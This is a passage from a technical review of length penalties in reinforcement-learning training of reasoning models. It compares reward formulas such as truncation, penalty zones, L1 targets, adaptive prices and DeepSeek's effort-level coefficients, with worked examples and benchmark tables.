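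A correct response receives λ, which falls linearly with length from +0.5 for the shortest response in its group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. The trainer multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. Suppose a group has wrong answers at 1,000 and 5,000 tokens and right answers at 2,000 and 4,000. Before weighting, the right answers receive +0.25 and −0.25, the short wrong answer receives 0, and the long wrong answer receives −0.5.

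Applying a length penalty to wrong answers targets the responses that are often longest, but it also makes a quick wrong answer score higher than a long failed attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time with 10,000 tokens of work and never with a 100-token guess, and a correct answer earns 1 before the penalty. If every answer loses 0.01 per thousand tokens, the long attempt earns 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 on average and the guess earns −0.001, so training favors the guess. If only correct answers are penalized, the long attempt earns 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 on average and the guess earns nothing, so training favors the long attempt. A model that learns to guess also stops producing the rare successes from which it could have learned to solve the problem.

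GRPO makes this worse on problems that every rollout gets wrong. Without a length penalty on wrong answers, such a problem has no effect on training. Under Kimi's formula, wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens receive length rewards of 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, their advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, whether the weight on the length reward is 1 or 0.01. The problem then only trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

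Yuan and colleagues applied Kimi's length reward from the first step of training, and the models collapsed. In the DeepScaleR recipe, responses shrank to an average of 9 tokens and accuracy was zero on all five mathematics tests. On logic puzzles, one model scored 9%, compared with 79% under the ordinary reward. Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.01 did not stop responses from shortening rapidly. Moonshot had avoided this by training without the penalty first, because its preliminary experiments suggested that an early penalty could slow learning. It then applied the penalty again in a separate phase, with a much lower maximum length, to produce a model with shorter reasoning. Yuan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against starting the penalty early, not against the full Kimi recipe. They mainly fixed the problem by applying the length reward only to correct responses and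 taking the shortest and longest lengths from those responses alone. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also restricts its length rewards to correct answers.

Penalizing length only in correct answers reduces the risk that accuracy will collapse but does not remove it. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model under several rewards for 1,200 steps each. One reward deducted 0.3 × length/8,192 from every answer, right or wrong, which is about 0.037 per thousand tokens. After 400 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%, but by the end it was 68.0%, and the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561. The model solved none of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 30% before training. When Lee and colleagues gave a bonus for brevity only to correct answers, one run ended at 84.4% on MATH500 with an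 average of 2,255 tokens, but a second run with a different random start collapsed to 59.6%, which they attribute to over-compression of the correct answers. Two runs of a small model can't establish how often this happens, but they show that one successful run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Some penalties applied to every answer, right or wrong, have worked. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) deducted 0.5 × length/maximum length from every answer's reward on a yes-or-no task about stories, and both accuracy and efficiency improved. Shorter reasoning may do little harm on simple yes-or-no questions, and the paper predicts that the balance will be harder to strike in long-form writing.

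*AALC* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a length reward that is independent of correctness, but withholds it until accuracy on a separate set of problems nears its target. Compared with ordinary training, this halved the length of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH, from 557 to 271 tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged at 82.8%. The length reward had a weight of one millionth. In tests on another model, a weight ten times smaller did not curb wordiness, while one ten times larger lowered accuracy from 73% to 71% and saved only about 30 more tokens. Such a small weight can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

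A few designs reverse the length penalty for wrong answers. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AutoThink, a method in which the reward falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for wrong ones. This encourages the model to keep reasoning on problems it can't yet solve, but it could also reward padding.

### Cut-offs and penalty zones

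A trainer can instead leave length free up to a limit and treat any longer attempt as a failure:

R = 1 if the answer is correct and no longer than the limit, and R = 0 otherwise

The program that generates the rollouts can stop them at a length limit, so no formula for length is necessary. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with three limits. The token counts in the table are averages over four mathematics tests.

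| Limit during training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| 8,192 tokens | 81.8% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
| 6,144 tokens | 80.9% | 20.2% | 2,009 |
| 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 19.2% | 1,646 |

Responses became much shorter than the limit required. On MATH500, a limit of 8,192 tokens reduced the average response length from 5,042 tokens to 1,795. Length varies between attempts, so a model whose responses average 5,000 tokens sometimes exceeds the limit and loses the whole reward. Training presumably favors a lower average that leaves a safe margin.

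The cut-off did most of its harm on hard problems. Over 75% of the original model's responses to AIME problems were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. At the start of training, the limit stopped more than 45% of all attempts. A sound argument stopped one step before its conclusion gets the same reward as nonsense. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues proposed a step reward called LASER, which gives every correct answer its full reward and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer is within a target length. The limit is much higher than the target, for example 16,384 tokens with a target of 4,096, so long correct answers still count as correct.

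Training under a limit is different from imposing one only at use. When Arora and Zanette cut off their original 7-billion-parameter model at 8,000 tokens without training it, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 55.7% to 41.0%. On MATH500, the truncated model scored 88.6% with an average of 3,321 tokens. The model trained with α = 0.1, which had a chance to learn to finish its arguments in less space, scored 92.1% with an average of 2,824.

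A penalty zone replaces the sudden loss at the limit with a slope. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds a length term to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The term is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and then falls in a straight line to −1 at 20,480, where generation stops:

length term = (16,384 − length) / 4,096 inside the zone

A right answer at 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong one earns −1.5. The penalty is zero for the first 16,384 tokens and about 0.24 per thousand after that. On a scale where a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one 1, this is 0.12 per thousand, nine times the break-even penalty in the earlier example. The penalty is the same for right and wrong answers, but it gives a model little reason to guess, because a wrong answer of 500 tokens earns the same as one of 15,000.

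*DAPO* changed how it rewards overlong responses mainly to stabilize training rather than to save tokens, since punishing sound reasoning only for its length makes the reward noisy. It first ignored rollouts that hit the length limit, which raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. Another change brought accuracy to 38%, and adding the penalty zone then raised it to 41%.

The benefit depends on the task and on where the zone begins. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both techniques with a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, and neither helped. Ignoring the unfinished rollouts produced the longest responses, probably because nothing discouraged them. A penalty zone of 2,048 tokens produced the shortest responses, which limited the model's exploration and performance. *ReSPO* (2026) starts its zone at 4,096 tokens, much earlier than *DAPO*, and ends it at 8,192. Because this zone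 covers half of the allowed length, it is closer to a linear deduction than to a safeguard against runaway responses.

### A target length in the prompt

With all these rewards, the trainer settles the trade-off before anyone uses the model. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose a length instead. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

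R = correct − α × |target − length|

with α at 0.0003 per token, or 0.3 per thousand. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 1 at exactly that length and 0.7 at either 0 or 2,000 tokens. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens earns −0.3. This formula charges wrong answers as well, and at a high price, but it doesn't drive the model toward instant guesses, because a guess of 10 tokens would miss the target by almost as much as an answer of 2,000.

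The resulting model, L1-Exact, wastes tokens on easy problems, since it loses reward for finishing early. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained it further to treat the number as a maximum:

R = correct × (α × (target − length) + 0.5), limited to values between 0 and 1

This version, L1-Max, gives a correct answer 0.5 if it is exactly at the target length and more if it is shorter. With α again at 0.0003, a correct answer gets 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under the target and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens over. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. The gradual decline beyond the target matters for learning, because a sudden drop to zero would give slight and large overruns the same reward.

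Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 700 steps with an exact length target, then for 120 more with a maximum length. On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average response length was within about 3% of the target. On subjects outside its training, the error was 20 to 40%. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the target brought a similar gain. At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, a method that forces an answer at the limit or inserts "Wait" to prolong the reasoning.

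L1-Exact scored about 1% lower than a model trained with the same 4,000-token window but no length term, and L1-Max matched that model. Neither comparison measures any accuracy lost to the short window itself, and Aggarwal and Welleck expect longer windows to improve the results. Someone also has to choose the target length. A user who asks for 500 tokens on a problem that needs 5,000 will get a short answer that is probably wrong.

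Liu and colleagues found that L1-Max's reward rose steadily in training with a window of 4,096 tokens but fluctuated and lagged behind other methods with a window of 16,384. They suggest that spreading targets over such a wide range gives the model too few examples near any one length. The South Korean company Naver trained its own model with both L1 rewards. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it used only five targets (1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens) so that the model would learn to control its length faster. It trained for about 300 steps with the exact reward and 100 with the maximum.

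*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) combines a budget that varies from task to task with *DAPO*'s penalty zone. The zone begins at the task's budget, which can limit resources other than tokens. The reward does not penalize use within the budget, so unlike L1-Max, it gives the model no reason to finish well below the budget.

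## How length penalties misfire in training, and the repairs

A length penalty affects a model only after the training algorithm has turned rewards into advantages. GRPO does this by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can distort a sensible reward. As a result, a penalty that looks negligible can shorten traces drastically, and training can make a correct answer less probable because it was long.

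### Why a smaller penalty may not be a weaker one

Take the linear deduction, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length, and suppose that every rollout in a group is correct. Let Lᵢ be the length of rollout i, L̄ the mean length and s the standard deviation of the lengths. The mean reward is then 1 − γL̄ and the standard deviation of the rewards is γs, so

Aᵢ = [(1 − γLᵢ) − (1 − γL̄)] / γs = −(Lᵢ − L̄) / s

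When every sampled answer to a problem is correct, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the length-penalty coefficient γ. Four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether γ is 0.05 per thousand tokens or a thousandth of that. Answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens get the same four advantages, so training pushes as hard to save three tokens as to save 3,000. For the shortest and longest answers, this push is even stronger than the push for correctness when half the answers are right, where right answers get +1 and wrong ones −1.

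When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the gap between them accounts for most of the standard deviation, so a small γ has little effect. Lowering γ therefore weakens the penalty on problems the model sometimes fails, but leaves it at full strength on problems the model always solves.

This fits the heavy losses on grade-school problems in *Think Dense, Not Long*, which also occurred in the paper's second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. That model's responses on GSM8K shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the 2025 AIME, its accuracy fell by fewer points, from 31.1% to 27.5%. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) also found that traces collapsed quickly when training problems were too easy, and that accuracy was hard to maintain when too many groups in a batch had a length penalty.

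Arora and Zanette avoided the problem by not dividing. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which comes mostly from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If that standard deviation is 0.4 and γ is 0.05 per thousand tokens, the four answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens get advantages from +0.19 to −0.19, and halving γ roughly halves them.

### Wrong answers in the baseline

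Subtracting the mean reward can also cause problems. In this group of four rollouts, γ is again 0.05 per thousand tokens and the mean is 0.525.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.80 | +0.84 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.80 | +0.84 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.61 |

The third rollout solved the problem, but the update makes it less probable.

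*Think Dense, Not Long* attributes such results partly to what it calls the dilution of the length baseline. Let ρ be the share of the group that is correct and L̄ the average length of the correct answers. Before the division, a correct answer's advantage is

(1 − ρ) − γ × (length − ρL̄)

The paper argues that the formula should compare the answer's length with L̄. Wrong answers earn nothing and have no length term, so they lower the length used for comparison to ρL̄. In the example, ρ is 0.75 and L̄ is 6,000, so the formula compares the 10,000-token answer with 4,500 tokens. The deduction is 0.275, which exceeds the credit of 0.25 for being right. Comparing the answer with 6,000 tokens would have given a deduction of 0.20 and an advantage of +0.05.

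The same expression can also be written as

(1 − ρ)(1 − γL̄) − γ × (length − L̄)

In this form, the second term is the undiluted penalty. Wrong answers therefore reduce the credit for being right, in this case by 30%, without increasing the penalty for an extra token relative to other correct answers. A long correct answer most easily ends up with a negative advantage when most of the group is correct, because the credit is then small. If only one rollout in a group of four is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 whatever its length, provided its reward is still positive. This makes dilution a less convincing explanation for losses on very hard problems, where the paper predicts it will be most severe.

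The paper also argues that a single γ is too harsh for hard problems and too lenient for easy ones. With a fixed penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer to an easy problem loses 0.05 and a 12,000-token answer to a competition problem loses 0.60, even if both needed every token. But the claim about easy problems doesn't hold under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the penalty strong on easy problems regardless of γ.

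The proposed repair, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage, calculates one advantage for accuracy across the whole group and another for length among the correct answers only. It multiplies the length advantage by ρ, so the penalty shrinks on problems that the model rarely solves. On the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it averaged 68.5% accuracy over four tests with 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens for training without a penalty.

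Removing one part of the repair at a time suggests that scaling by ρ protects accuracy. Without it, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 21.9% instead of 26.5%. When the two advantages were not separated, accuracy changed by about a point or less, but average length on the AIME rose from 9,616 to 11,111 tokens. If dilution mainly caused excessive penalties, restoring it in this way should have made responses shorter. The paper attributes the increase to wrong answers weakening the length signal, which is hard to reconcile with its original argument that they exaggerate it.

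### Separate scales for accuracy and length

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify a related problem with adding several rewards together before computing advantages. Suppose a rollout can earn one point for a right answer and one for staying within a length limit. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better rollout the same advantage whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the rollout with 2 points is both correct and within the limit.

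Their method normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = w₁ × (normalized accuracy reward) + w₂ × (normalized length reward)

A final step rescales these sums across the batch. The better rollout now gets twice as much advantage in the second case as in the first. Multiplying the length reward by a constant still has no effect, but changing the weight w₂ does, because it is applied after the division and does not cancel.

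Liu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and GDPO using the same data and rewards, including one point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO also left fewer responses over the limit, at most 6.5% compared with up to 10.8% for GRPO. It reduced but did not eliminate the loss of accuracy on this hard test, and GRPO was slightly ahead on some easier tests.

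Even when the rewards are normalized separately, a model can learn to satisfy the length reward before the accuracy reward. With either GDPO or GRPO, the smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 made almost no difference on the 7-billion-parameter model, probably because it is much easier to write a short answer than a correct one. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The model trained this way with GDPO scored 57.7% on the AIME, above the original model, although 12.3% of its responses now exceeded the limit. With GRPO and the same reward, the score was 53.3%, and 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit.

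The paper also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, on a task in which models call software tools. The small model never learned the required output format, but it got the format right 76% of the time with the division. The format reward may have been too small to matter without rescaling, since it ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Dropping the division worked for Arora and Zanette, but it evidently doesn't work for every combination of rewards.

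### Charging less for hard problems

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) introduced the Adaptive Length Penalty, or ALP, which sets a separate token price for each problem during training. In outline,

token price = β × solve rate

where the solve rate is the share of the current rollouts that are correct. With β at 0.05 per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer loses 0.47 on a problem that 15 of 16 rollouts solve, but only 0.03 on one that a single rollout solves. The rollouts are needed for training anyway, so this estimate of difficulty costs nothing extra. According to the paper, ALP-trained models cut redundant exploration and repeated verification but kept the structure of their solutions.

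The solve rate is an imperfect guide to how much thinking a problem needs because it measures how often the model succeeds at its current length, not how often it would succeed with less reasoning. If a model solves a problem 15 times out of 16 because it works through every case, ALP penalizes the length of that work at nearly the full rate. The rate falls only after shorter attempts have started to fail.

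Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, applied the same idea to *DAPO*'s length penalty, which affects only responses close to the maximum length. They multiplied the penalty on correct answers by the solve rate, but applied the full penalty to wrong and unfinished answers. They then trained a 15-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point, once with the scaled penalty and once with a fixed one.

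| Test | Original model | Fixed penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA (science) | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

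The scaled penalty gave higher accuracy on all four tests but made responses somewhat longer. On the AIME problems that the fixed-penalty model solved least often, the scaled penalty led to longer attempts and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. Some of that gain may be an artifact, because Pardinas and colleagues selected these problems using the fixed-penalty model's own results, which partly reflect chance. On the easiest problems, correct answers became 6% shorter.

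Neither method prevents γ from canceling. When every rollout is correct, the solve rate is 1 and the rollouts differ only in length. The penalty zone limits the damage, because all correct answers that end before the zone earn the same reward and get an advantage of zero.

### Waiting until the model is right

A trainer can also delay the length penalty until training accuracy is improving steadily. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a "lazy" penalty of this kind in *Shorten After You're Right*. It applies only to correct answers that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set margin.

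The margin keeps the penalty from rewarding savings of only a few tokens. If the shortest correct answer has 1,000 tokens and the margin is 500, four correct answers of 1,000 to 1,003 tokens all earn the same reward, so the update doesn't favor the shorter ones. Averaged over the course of training, responses were 40% shorter on logic puzzles, where performance rose by 14 points, and 33% shorter on mathematics, with no loss of performance. Averaging over training steps counts the tokens saved during training as well as afterwards, which matters because generating rollouts takes up much of the computation.

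The first condition, penalizing only correct answers, is common, although Lee and colleagues consider it an open question why this makes training more stable. With this condition alone, groups of correct answers can still drive length down indefinitely, and the margin helps prevent that.

Other methods make the penalty depend on accuracy throughout training. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes one that turns off the penalty when a batch's accuracy drops. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises or lowers the penalty gradually as performance changes. It reports more than 50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy, and more stable training than with a fixed penalty.

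### A price that adjusts itself

Instead of choosing a price, a trainer can choose an average length and let the price follow. This treats training as a constrained optimization problem, in which the model should be as accurate as possible while its average response stays within a target. Two methods, LEASH and LACONIC, update the price λ after each batch in almost the same way:

new λ = old λ + η × (average length / target − 1)

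Both also keep λ between a minimum and a maximum. With a target of 4,000 tokens and an η of 0.005, λ rises by 0.005 per step if responses average 8,000 tokens and falls by 0.0025 per step if they average 2,000.

The reward itself charges only for tokens beyond the target:

R = score for correctness − λ × max(0, length / target − 1)

The maximum is necessary because, without it, a response shorter than the target earns a bonus for every token it saves. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the maximum in *LACONIC*, responses became extremely short early in training.

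The methods differ in whether they penalize wrong answers for length. LEASH scores a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1 and never lets the total fall below −1, so length can't lower a wrong answer's score. LACONIC scores them 1 and 0 and penalizes both for length. It therefore caps λ so that a long correct answer always beats a short wrong one. With a target of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 2,000 / (4,000 − 2,000) = 1. Liu and colleagues also prove, under idealized conditions, that penalizing only the tokens beyond the target lowers reward by at most target/maximum. Here that is half the total reward, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the guarantee is very loose.

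For LEASH, Li and colleagues compared the adjustable price with a constant one on the same models.

| Model and target | Original | Constant price | Adjustable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
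| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

These are averages over four mathematics competitions. The adjustable penalty weight helped the small model most and made almost no difference to the larger one at the tighter target, where both versions lost more than five points. On questions outside mathematics, the larger model did slightly better with the constant weight at the 12,000-token target (71.2% against 70.4%), although the paper's text attributes that gain to the adjustable version. The comparison used only one constant weight for each target, so a better-chosen constant might have done as well as the adjustable one.

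Both methods still divide by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in a group is correct and some exceed the target, λ cancels just as γ does, so lowering it has no effect until it reaches zero. This may be why LEASH shortened responses too much. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the small model's training responses ended up at around 2,000, even though λ had been falling since about step 150.

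### Charging individual steps

All the repairs so far penalize a trace as a whole, giving every token the same advantage. SWAP, the method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead puts the largest penalties on the parts that contribute least. It splits a trace into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each one, measures the log-probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. A step's gain is the change in this log-probability since the previous step.

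SWAP uses the median length of the group's correct answers as its target and penalizes longer answers in proportion to the excess. It divides the total penalty among the answer's steps, giving each a share proportional to e^(−gain/τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer has 3,000 tokens, and the total penalty is 0.5. If the answer's three steps have gains of 0, 0 and 2 and τ is 1, their penalties are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.03. SWAP also rewards steps that raise the log-probability above its previous peak. Each token receives the rewards and penalties for its own step and all later ones, so a step that lays groundwork can be rewarded for later progress.

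The method is inherently biased against checks that confirm an answer. Once the model is confident of the right answer, checking it again adds little to its log-probability, so that step receives a large share of the penalty.

Li and colleagues trained several variants of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The averages in this table cover five mathematics tests.

| Variant | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
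|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Whole-trace penalty, no step rewards | 79.5% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 85.7% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 86.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 86.5% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The whole-trace penalty cut length by over 56% and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 points. According to the paper, the penalty removed essential steps, but average accuracy over the five tests rose slightly. That variant also lacked the rewards for progress. Those rewards account for most of the difference in accuracy, since the model did almost as well with them and no length penalty. Targeting the penalty at unhelpful steps saved a further 25% of the tokens compared with spreading it evenly, but did not improve average accuracy.

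### The case for plain truncation

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue in *DLER* (2025) that most of this effort is misplaced. They use the crudest penalty, a score of zero for any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, and blame its poor reputation on the training algorithm. Their recipe changes three things.

First, it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group, because truncation makes rewards within a group noisy. Second, it loosens the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. GRPO ignores tokens that go beyond this limit, and many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open new lines of reasoning. Third, it replaces problems on which all 16 rollouts get the same score. At the start of training, every rollout scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because all the attempts were too long. Without this filter,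 responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the model could have used 4,000 without penalty.

The full recipe cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. It also slightly raised accuracy on all five mathematics tests, including from 55.4% to 55.6% on the 2024 AIME. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation raised AIME accuracy by about three points over GRPO at a similar response length.

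Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the claim. They kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the length penalty, testing truncation, a cosine-shaped penalty, L1-Max and LASER. Each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, but none of the more elaborate penalties was clearly better than truncation. Truncation also reduced the compute needed for training, because rollouts could stop at the limit.

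That comparison covers four penalties on one model and leaves out ALP, SWAP and any self-adjusting penalty weight. *DLER*'s main comparisons with rival methods are weaker evidence because they use other teams' released models, some of which were trained on different data. LEASH's comparisons with L1 and LASER have the same weakness. GDPO, *Apriel-Reasoner*, LEASH and SWAP each have at least one controlled test, but only against a simpler version of the same training. Pardinas and colleagues state that they did not run a matched comparison with *DLER*. The lazy penalty was likewise compared with its authors' own baselines. Together, these results give little basis for ranking the repairs against one another.

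Other experiments support part of *DLER*'s case. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that a short limit on training responses may itself teach brevity, which makes it unclear how much of the shortening is due to length rewards. In the LACONIC experiments, ordinary GRPO with no length term cut one model's responses from 9,940 tokens to 4,892, presumably because training responses could not exceed about 4,000 tokens. LACONIC cut them to 2,914, so most of the reduction did not require its adjustable length penalty. Average accuracy fell from 46.7% before training to 44.5% with GRPO and 44.6% with LACONIC.

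Even with good optimization, truncation lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. When Liu and colleagues trained it with truncation at 6,000 tokens, its responses became 55% shorter and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspected that the public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7%, and responses were still 46% shorter than before training.

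## Effort settings: training one model under many token prices

A target length like L1's is hard to choose without knowing how difficult the problem is. *E1* describes a training method that instead lets the user control relative effort by asking for more or less reasoning. At the highest effort, the model adapts the length to the problem's difficulty. Commercial effort settings generally work this way too. DeepSeek published the formulas behind one of them in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which describes a 552-billion-parameter model that the company began serving to customers in September 2026.

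### A token price for each effort number

DeepSeek adds a line to the model's instructions that states an effort level from 1 to 100 and explains that higher values mean more thorough reasoning. The model learned to respond to this line because the number also set the penalty for each token during reinforcement learning.

In training, the model attempts each problem several times at each of a few effort levels. An attempt with ℓ reasoning tokens at effort b loses

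deduction = min(C, k(b) × ℓ / L)

where L is a reference length that sets the scale and C is a cap on the deduction. The coefficient k(b) falls exponentially as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

At b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, the coefficient is k₀. Raising the effort by τ multiplies the coefficient by 1/e, or about 0.37. The token price is k(b)/L, where k(b) is the coefficient at effort b. DeepSeek gives the formulas but not the values of k₀, τ, L or C, so the following example uses assumed values. If τ is about 36, the price halves with every 25 points of effort, so a price of 0.04 per thousand tokens at effort 25 falls to 0.02 at effort 50, 0.01 at 75 and 0.005 at 100.

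The training program compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same problem and the same effort. Suppose that, at effort 25, two correct answers take 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and receive rewards of 0.92 and 0.84. At effort 100, two correct answers take 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and receive 0.98 and 0.96. If all four were in one group, the mean reward would be 0.925, so the 2,000-token answer would get a slightly negative advantage, although it is the better of the two low-effort answers, and the 8,000-token answer would get a positive one. With separate groups, the shorter answer gets a positive advantage at both levels, 0.04 at effort 25 and 0.01 at effort 100.

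Those figures assume that the program only subtracts each group's mean, which is all that DeepSeek's main description mentions. If the program also divided by the group's standard deviation, the token price would cancel out in groups where every attempt was correct, and those groups would push the model toward brevity equally at effort 25 and effort 100. An appendix refers to "subgroup reward normalization", which leaves some doubt about which version DeepSeek used.

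The deduction applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. With a cap of 0.4, a correct answer of any length scores at least 0.6, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. The cap doesn't remove the usual drawback of penalizing wrong answers for length, which is that it encourages the model to guess on problems it seldom solves.

### Where reasoning should stop

DeepSeek justifies the exponential formula with a short derivation. Let p(ℓ) be the probability that the model solves a given problem after ℓ reasoning tokens. Below the cap, the average reward is p(ℓ) − price × ℓ, and it is highest where

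p′(ℓ) = price

A model should stop reasoning when another token would raise its probability of solving the problem by no more than the penalty per token. This is Russell and Wefald's rule, with a penalty that the trainer chooses.

To get a length from the rule, DeepSeek assumes that the marginal gain shrinks exponentially. Take a problem on which it is 0.1 × exp(−ℓ/5), with ℓ in thousands of tokens. The first thousand tokens raise the solve probability by about 9 percentage points, and unlimited reasoning would raise it by 50. At a price of 0.02 per thousand, the best length satisfies

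0.1 × exp(−ℓ/5) = 0.02, so ℓ = 5 × ln 5 ≈ 8.05

or about 8,000 tokens. The eighth thousand adds 2.2 points, slightly more than it costs, while the ninth would add only 1.8.

The accuracy given up is everything the model would have gained by continuing. Adding up the remaining gains gives price × 5, which is 0.10, or 10 points. For a problem with marginal gain a × exp(−ℓ/s), the general results are

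best length = s × ln(a / price)

accuracy given up = s × price

as long as the price is below a. If it isn't, the model does best to answer without reasoning. The table applies these formulas to the example at the assumed prices.

| Effort | Price per thousand tokens | Best length | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 4,600 tokens | 20 points |
| 50 | 0.02 | 8,000 tokens | 10 points |
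| 75 | 0.01 | 11,500 tokens | 5 points |
| 100 | 0.005 | 15,000 tokens | 2.5 points |

Each halving of the token price adds about 3,500 tokens and halves the loss, so the same number of extra tokens recovers 10 points, then 5, then 2.5.

The formula is exponential so that ten more points of effort should add about as many tokens at the bottom of the scale as at the top. If the token price had instead fallen in equal steps, from 0.04 to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the steps would have added 1,400, 2,000 and 3,500 tokens.

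### Why slow problems lose most

The accuracy lost depends on the price and on s, which measures how slowly accuracy rises with more reasoning. The next table compares three problems at a price of 0.02. Unlimited reasoning would raise accuracy by 50 points on each.

| s | Gain from the first 1,000 tokens | Best length | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 points | 3,200 tokens | 2 points |
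| 5 | 9 points | 8,000 tokens | 10 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 4,500 tokens | 40 points |

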